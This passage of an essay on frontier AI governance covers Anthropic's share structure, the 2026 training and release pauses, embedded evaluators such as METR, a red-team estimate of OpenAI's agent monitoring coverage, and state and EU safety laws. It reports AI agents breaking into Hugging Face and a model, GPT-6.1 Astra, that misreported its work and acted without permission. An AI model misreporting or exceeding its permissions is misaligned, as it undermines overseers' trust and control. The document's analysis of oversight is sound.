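In an ordinary company, investors who dislike an expensive delay can vote out the directors who allowed it. Anthropic has made this almost impossible by dividing its stock into five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the classes work.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share of profits |
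|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

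A large investor that wanted to replace Dario Amodei for delaying a model could complain or sell its shares, but it could not force a change. Although the board can dismiss him, the trust chooses most of the directors, and the co-founders can outvote everyone else in electing the rest.

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust adds to the public benefit corporation form through a special class of shares. Without the trust, stockholders would choose all the directors who are supposed to balance stockholders' interests against everyone else's.

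However, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the co-founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Both groups own stock or are likely to, so they would gain from a higher share price. Each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion each.

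Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is empty. They could judge whether the company was treating the public fairly, but they would probably need others to tell them whether a model's alignment tests were good enough, and Anthropic's staff know those tests best.

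Outside investors could also gain influence if the co-founders disagreed. When most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use their Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. If 60% of public votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the co-founders' votes would too, so the public would decide the result. A disagreement among the seven co-founders about a costly safety measure might therefore give investors more influence, but mainly in a dispute over directors, because stockholders don't vote on when to train or release a model.

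Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, far more than any safety spending the company has disclosed, but the fund is not a budget for monitoring or securing Claude.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission and not stockholders' profits, which on paper is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance different interests. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release.

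But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The terms could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a Harvard scholar who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to list the company at a reasonable valuation. The scholar thought Anthropic's model was better but noted that a supermajority of its investors could end the trust. These comments were made in June, before the new share classes gave the co-founders most of the votes.

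Neither structure protects a company from pressure that doesn't involve votes. If Anthropic's share price fell, it would have to offer more stock to hire the same engineer or raise the same amount of money. Customers can also leave, regardless of what the trust or the foundation decides.

### Delays in 2026

| When | Decision | Length or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic keeps its Mythos-class models from general release | More than three months |
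| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models it is preparing for release | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released |
| September | Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the general public | Restricted access |
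| November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic pauses general releases of new advanced models | Until safeguards catch up |

Anthropic had Mythos-class models ready in February, but most customers had to wait until June 9 for Fable 5, the version with full safeguards. The wait gave Anthropic time to build classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry. The company still made some sales in the meantime, because vetted partners could buy Mythos Preview at more than twice the later price of Mythos 5. The Next Web notes that Anthropic also filed confidentially for its stock market listing on June 1 and published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown on June 5.

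The summer pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own models. Anthropic also stopped some cybersecurity tests. By September it had resumed most of the paused training, but some environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI was slowing development and releases because of security and alignment concerns.

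Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Roon, a popular AI commentator, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time companies would act "proactively", before a loss of control.

OpenAI came closer to that in September, when it dropped a model it had planned to launch in October. Two weeks earlier, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) had reported Altman's view that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast the company moves. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't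 done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

This is some of the best evidence that safety concerns can stop a product. The model was nearly finished, it had a launch window, and OpenAI named the faults its researchers had found. But the same faults would have annoyed customers, who don't want an agent that misreports its work, so a purely commercial company might also have held the model back. OpenAI also gave up only weeks of sales, because it moved straight on to more capable models and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by early December.

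Anthropic announced its own training delay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

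Delaying pretraining makes sense for security because it gives the company time to improve its defences before it has a new model to protect. Delaying release protects the public from misuse of the product, but the weights are already on the company's servers, where they could be stolen, and staff may already be using the model.

OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. Google's closest equivalent is its decision on Gemini 4 Argon, although that decision restricted access to a finished model rather than delaying a new one.

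### How much is six weeks worth?

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then over a delay of t months it grows by:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6) − 1

| Delay | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| Six weeks | 30% |
| Three and a half months | 96% |
| Six months | 217% |

Over six weeks, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 35. That difference would be noticeable between two products on sale at the same time, but a customer could easily overlook it if the older one were cheaper or more reliable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

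The growth figures are best read as an upper limit on what Anthropic loses, because it can still improve its existing models through later stages of training during the six weeks that pretraining is on hold.

The financial cost of delaying a new model depends on how much the model would add to sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $5.6 billion a month, a model that raised revenue by 10% (an invented figure) would bring in an extra $560 million a month, so releasing it six weeks late would cost about $775 million. That is roughly three times the assumed annual cost of the 250 engineers, and it excludes revenue lost from any customers who switch to a rival permanently.

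Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait loses much less than two weeks of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would speed up their work by 20%, the wait loses 2.8 days of work at the old pace. But if it doubled their pace, the wait would lose 14 days, and Anthropic would be giving up that time in the area it tells investors its business depends on.

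### Doubts about the delays

Outsiders can't see what would have happened without a delay. A company may announce that it has postponed training by six weeks when it was not ready to start anyway, because it was waiting for chips, data or staff. If d is the delay it announces and s is the time it would have had to wait regardless, the real delay is:

real delay = d − s, or zero if s is larger than d

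If Anthropic's data centre would not have been ready for four weeks, a six-week postponement set it back by only two.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests, similarly, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and may now be using its chips for the later stages of their training, as it would in any normal cycle. Another replies that Amodei has made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but it is less reassuring if the schedule simply had some slack, since staff may honestly disagree about when training would have begun.

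Companies can also benefit commercially from delaying a model's general release, because selling it only to selected partners lets them charge more while they are short of chips. Better security for model weights protects a trade secret, and a reputation for caution helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his main example of a "race to the top", in which competition makes companies safer.

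A delay that helps the business can still make the world safer, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted sharply. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that events have sometimes forced its decisions. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead its rivals about how much those practices matter.

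Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies had yet to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls. A published schedule would address part of his objection, since people could check whether companies kept to it. But it would also tell competitors when to expect the next model, which is one reason companies keep such plans secret.

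Some critics think the delays are real but much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than a six-week delay. The US lead over China is also far shorter than the time needed, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

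Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts numbers on the familiar argument against stopping alone. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops the technology quickly, and only 60% when a less careful company does, then stopping makes a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on Anthropic being that much more careful than its rivals, which is hard to establish from outside. It is also much weaker against a delay shorter than Anthropic's lead, because a company that is three months ahead can wait six weeks and still be first.

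## Who checks the commitments when no law requires it?

People inside the companies do most of the checking. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one senior employee approve most decisions about releasing models, and outside reviewers comment later. Since October 2026, six employees of METR have also worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as its own staff. They can publish what they find, but the published terms give them no power to stop a model.

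A check has to pass four tests to be useful. The checker needs enough access to see a problem, enough expertise to recognise it and enough independence to report it. The report then needs consequences, meaning that someone acts on it. If each is a probability that depends on the earlier steps having succeeded, then:

chance that a check works = access × expertise × independence × consequences

Suppose the first three probabilities are 90% each, but the chance that anyone acts on the report is only 10%. The check then works about 7% of the time. Perfect access would raise that to 8%, while doubling the chance of action would raise it to 15%. Companies have recently done far more to improve access than to make action on the report more likely.

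### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions about training and releasing models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and is supposed to make sure the work has enough resources. The RSO also interprets the policy when its wording is unclear and receives reports that someone has broken it. An employee who thinks Anthropic released a model wrongly may therefore be complaining to the person who approved the release and chose the interpretation of the policy behind it.

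Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict. Staff can report violations anonymously and can choose another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk, but it does not have to tell the public.

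Employees can only report what they see. Anthropic used to promise the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has been required to show the unredacted version to only 200 employees. The others get a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred readers could still be a strong check. If each had an independent 2% chance of noticing and reporting a serious omission, the chance that at least one would do so is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But colleagues share assumptions, and many have a financial interest in the company, so the real chance is probably lower.

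The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. If marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, both bodies must approve the report, so either can veto it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. But the veto applies only if someone first decides that marginal risk plays that role, so a report that rates every risk as low in absolute terms needs no vote, even if the rating is wrong.

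The vote is also on a periodic report, so a model Anthropic launches between reports may already be on sale by the time of the vote. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board to sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They expect this to cost relatively little.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

More people have formal authority to stop a release at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but the board can reverse the executives' decision, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Both bodies depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell them, and a reversal after launch can't undo any harm the model has already done.

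Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a critical threshold only after a corporate governance body finds the safety argument adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies are internal councils, so this check is no more independent of the company than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Following the procedure and getting the answer right

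About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, that the right people approved it and that the board received its quarterly updates. Two competent reviewers should reach the same answer on these points, which makes the check cheap and hard to dispute. But Anthropic excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so a company could pass while badly underestimating the danger of its models.

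METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that in its own earlier research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A review that checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures would not have found these faults.

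Anthropic has to commission a review of a Risk Report's reasoning only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that an outside reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, but the trust's judgement alone is enough to establish that the public version omits too much. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

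The rule that makes outside review compulsory could soon apply for the first time, because Anthropic based its November declaration about this threshold on models it expected to build. Any large redactions in its Risk Report on such a model will require an outside review.

Reviewers work under fairly strong terms. They see almost everything, since Anthropic can withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publicly criticise the report and the company's conduct, and they must assess whether the public redactions are justified. But Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the trust, and then asks for public comments within 30 days, so the review may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier and may later require this.

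Anthropic also bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from acting as reviewers. Individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest either, and they cannot be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic. They can be friends with employees, which matters because AI safety is a small field.

### METR's reviews and investigations

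METR has done much of the outside checking so far. For example, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, but METR still had to take many of the company's statements on trust, and a developer determined to deceive the reviewers might have succeeded.

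Investigators who work on site depend less on the company's own account. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. Six days is very little time to study that much activity by a large group of agents, but the investigators could form their own view instead of reviewing OpenAI's.

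METR's broadest exercise covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), reports that METR had technical access to each of the four companies' models, reviewed private information about their capabilities, alignment and controls, and wrote a private report for each company.

METR openly describes the compromises it made to get this access in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. METR held back some unflattering claims and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also let companies leave silently, so readers cannot tell whether a company with poor results did so.

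The terms of METR's work in 2026 varied considerably.

| Work | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact; METR noted redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
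| Assessment of faster research at Anthropic, November | A private report and extensive unpublished data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and staff | No veto; redactions only in categories set in advance |

In the November assessment, METR was at least able to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see how much is missing, but it doesn't help them judge the evidence itself, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

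### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. He wants them to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

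Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that the METR team had begun to receive access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

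Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much better than those of the November assessment. But architecture could be a broad category in an assessment of how quickly AI is improving, because much of the evidence may concern how Anthropic builds its models.

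Giving an evaluator access also creates a security risk for the company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-like access would be a more valuable target.

Accenture's work is much larger in financial terms. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages $200 million a year each, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. By comparison, METR's recent fundraising brought in commitments of about $71 million. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models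 to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's own standard is that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but its staff rely on Claude, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

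No standards yet define what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. An evaluator could work inside a company but never learn about the meeting where executives weighed a safeguard against a launch date. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

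Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose members promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei describes this as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's across the industry. But the pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is weaker than Anthropic's own steps, because a company could partner with an auditor without giving it a desk, internal tools or the right to publish. OpenAI has let METR work on site, but only for limited periods. Google DeepMind and Meta took part in METR's four-company pilot, which also ended with a report rather than a permanent presence.

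### Can METR be independent?

Gyges (2026) offers the harshest criticism, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, is too small and has no real authority.

METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models that could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of its funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works there. The most recent link is a $10 million grant through a RAND programme. Gyges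 suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators too, but METR's published work is better evidence of how it behaves. METR criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have kept quiet about both. The pressure is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which redactions to object to, and METR's account of its pilot confirms that it does.

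METR's size is a more practical problem. It has about 35 employees, and six of them are on the team at Anthropic. Placing teams of six at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft as well would take 36 people, more than its entire staff. The new money should help, but experienced evaluators are scarce and AI companies can offer them far higher pay.

Gyges is most convincing on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Doing so would be embarrassing, especially after Amodei promoted the arrangement publicly, and METR could tell everyone what had happened. That threat gives METR some influence, but it would be weakest when a company had most to gain from ignoring a warning, such as just before launching a much better model than its rivals'.

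Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, raises a different problem in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. So even a fully independent evaluator with complete access could not certify that such a risk is low.

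### Public ratings

Rating organisations don't need the companies' permission, so they are more independent than any embedded evaluator, but they see much less. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers based on public documents and a company survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range.

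SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google DeepMind scored slightly below Meta in SaferAI's rating but well above it in the other rating, so a company's rank can depend on what is measured. Both sets of scores predate the break-ins of summer 2026 and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

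Raters give companies credit for what they write down, so a company with a careful document can score well despite poor practice. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for its contractors, no rater working from public documents could have known. Ratings are most useful for showing what a company has not promised or disclosed. They can also put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation, although a developer that competes mainly on price can ignore a D grade.

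### Who can see the spending and the monitoring?

At least once, outsiders have estimated how much of a company's internal agent use its monitors covered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did this at OpenAI. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's more capable models through its general programming interface, the estimate was about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

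The Codex figure is close to the 99.9% OpenAI had published for its coding agents, so that claim was roughly right. The larger gap was in traffic the claim did not cover, up to a quarter of which may have been outside the monitoring system. Someone who checked only the published number would have missed this, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators choose what to measure.

Safety spending is much harder to see. The table compares the main checks.

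| Check | Safety spending | Monitoring coverage | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Must oversee whether resources are sufficient | Yes, as part of running the policy | Yes, together with the chief executive |
| Annual procedural review | Not a stated part of the review | Not a stated part of the review | No |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Only if the report includes it | As far as the report describes it | No |
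| Embedded METR team | Could ask, but has no published right to it | Probably, through internal tools | No |
| Public ratings | Only what companies publish | Only what companies publish | No |

A Risk Report has to describe Anthropic's safeguards and how well they work, but not what they cost or how many people work on them. The policy does not define "sufficient resources", so there is no fixed standard for the RSO to meet or a reviewer to check. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

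Such a commitment would avoid Cotra's problem, because people already know how to count staff and computing power. OpenAI's 20% promise to its superalignment team is an example. The public learned only from press reports, about ten months later, that the team had not been getting the chips. An embedded evaluator with access to records of who was using the chips could have found out in days, if OpenAI had first agreed to a schedule for providing them to the team.

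## What does the law require, and what would a breach cost?

California makes it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published safety framework. New York will do the same in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million in each state, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The European Union can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of revenue.

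Lawsuits could cost far more, because damages can grow with the harm. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

### The four laws

California's law, SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of its wording.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
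|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one | Must publish and follow one | Part of a voluntary code |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the harm, under the code |
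| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No annual audit, but the Commission can demand access to a model |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage serious risks | None in the act | For staff who manage serious risks | Under general EU law |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

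The state laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties, and all the fines in the table, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, and that a developer anywhere in the world is covered if people in these states can use its models. But a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model below that threshold would escape all three laws.

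AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the level of protection required.

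New York requires slightly more detail. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules, and large developers pay the office's running costs. A developer that doesn't register with the office faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires them to examine the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may pay the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting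 firm that relies on the company's models would have one. The audit checks whether the company followed the rules but not whether it judged the danger correctly, which is also true of Anthropic's own annual review.

The California and Illinois whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer with a different job who notices that a monitor is off would have to rely on more general employment law.

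Industry pressure had already weakened some of these laws before they took effect. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the enacted law has none. Later changes also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Similarly, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act's maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final act omits audits and whistleblower protection.

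The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the act. Signatories must write a safety framework. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). METR (2025) drafted an outline of a framework based on the code, with a section on allocating "appropriate resources". The state laws don't require a framework to cover resources.

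### Why companies may promise less

Under these laws, a state can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, even if no law required that promise. Previously, the company risked mainly embarrassment. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of such a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

This gives companies a reason to write weaker promises. Suppose one developer promises to monitor all its internal agents and monitors 95% of them, while another promises to monitor "a suitable sample" and monitors 5%. Only the first has broken its framework, even though it is much more careful. A lawyer reviewing its next framework would probably suggest promising to monitor only a sample.

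Companies can also change a commitment in their framework instead of breaching it. All three states require a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but none requires a regulator to approve the change.

A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document. Anthropic has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. This makes sense because a voluntary policy can then include research goals and experimental commitments that a company would be reluctant to make if missing one could lead to a fine. But it also lets the company decide which of its promises a state can easily enforce.

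Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires may give companies less legal protection than they hope. SB 53 defines a framework as written procedures to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the document's title, so a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic's voluntary policy counts too, and a court would have to decide. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that knew it was ignoring its voluntary policy could break the law by publicly claiming to follow it.

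The EU's approach is less vulnerable to this problem because the code, rather than the company, sets the list of things to do. But much of the code still depends on the company's judgement about which risks are acceptable.

### Fines and revenue

The table shows how quickly a company with steady revenue of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, would earn enough to pay each fine.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
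|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| New York's original maximum for later violations | $30 million | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| EU maximum of 3% | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's turnover, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a company had revenue of $20 billion last year and $50 billion this year, its maximum fine would be $600 million, or a little over four days of current revenue. The percentage also applies to the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. A hypothetical group with $400 billion in turnover could owe $12 billion even if AI models brought in only a small part of its sales. The maximum fine is therefore a much greater threat to Google or Microsoft than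 to a company that sells only AI.

A company deciding whether to break a promise would compare the expected fine with what it would save. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Anthropic about $775 million. To match that, New York would have to prove 259 violations and win the maximum penalty each time. A single EU fine of $1.5 billion would be enough only if the company thought it had at least a 52% chance of being fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

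The state laws don't specify how to count violations. A prosecutor might treat each model, each document or each day as a separate violation, which would greatly increase the total fine. A company could lose more from the publicity than from the fine. At Anthropic's first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost its stockholders $17.5 billion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

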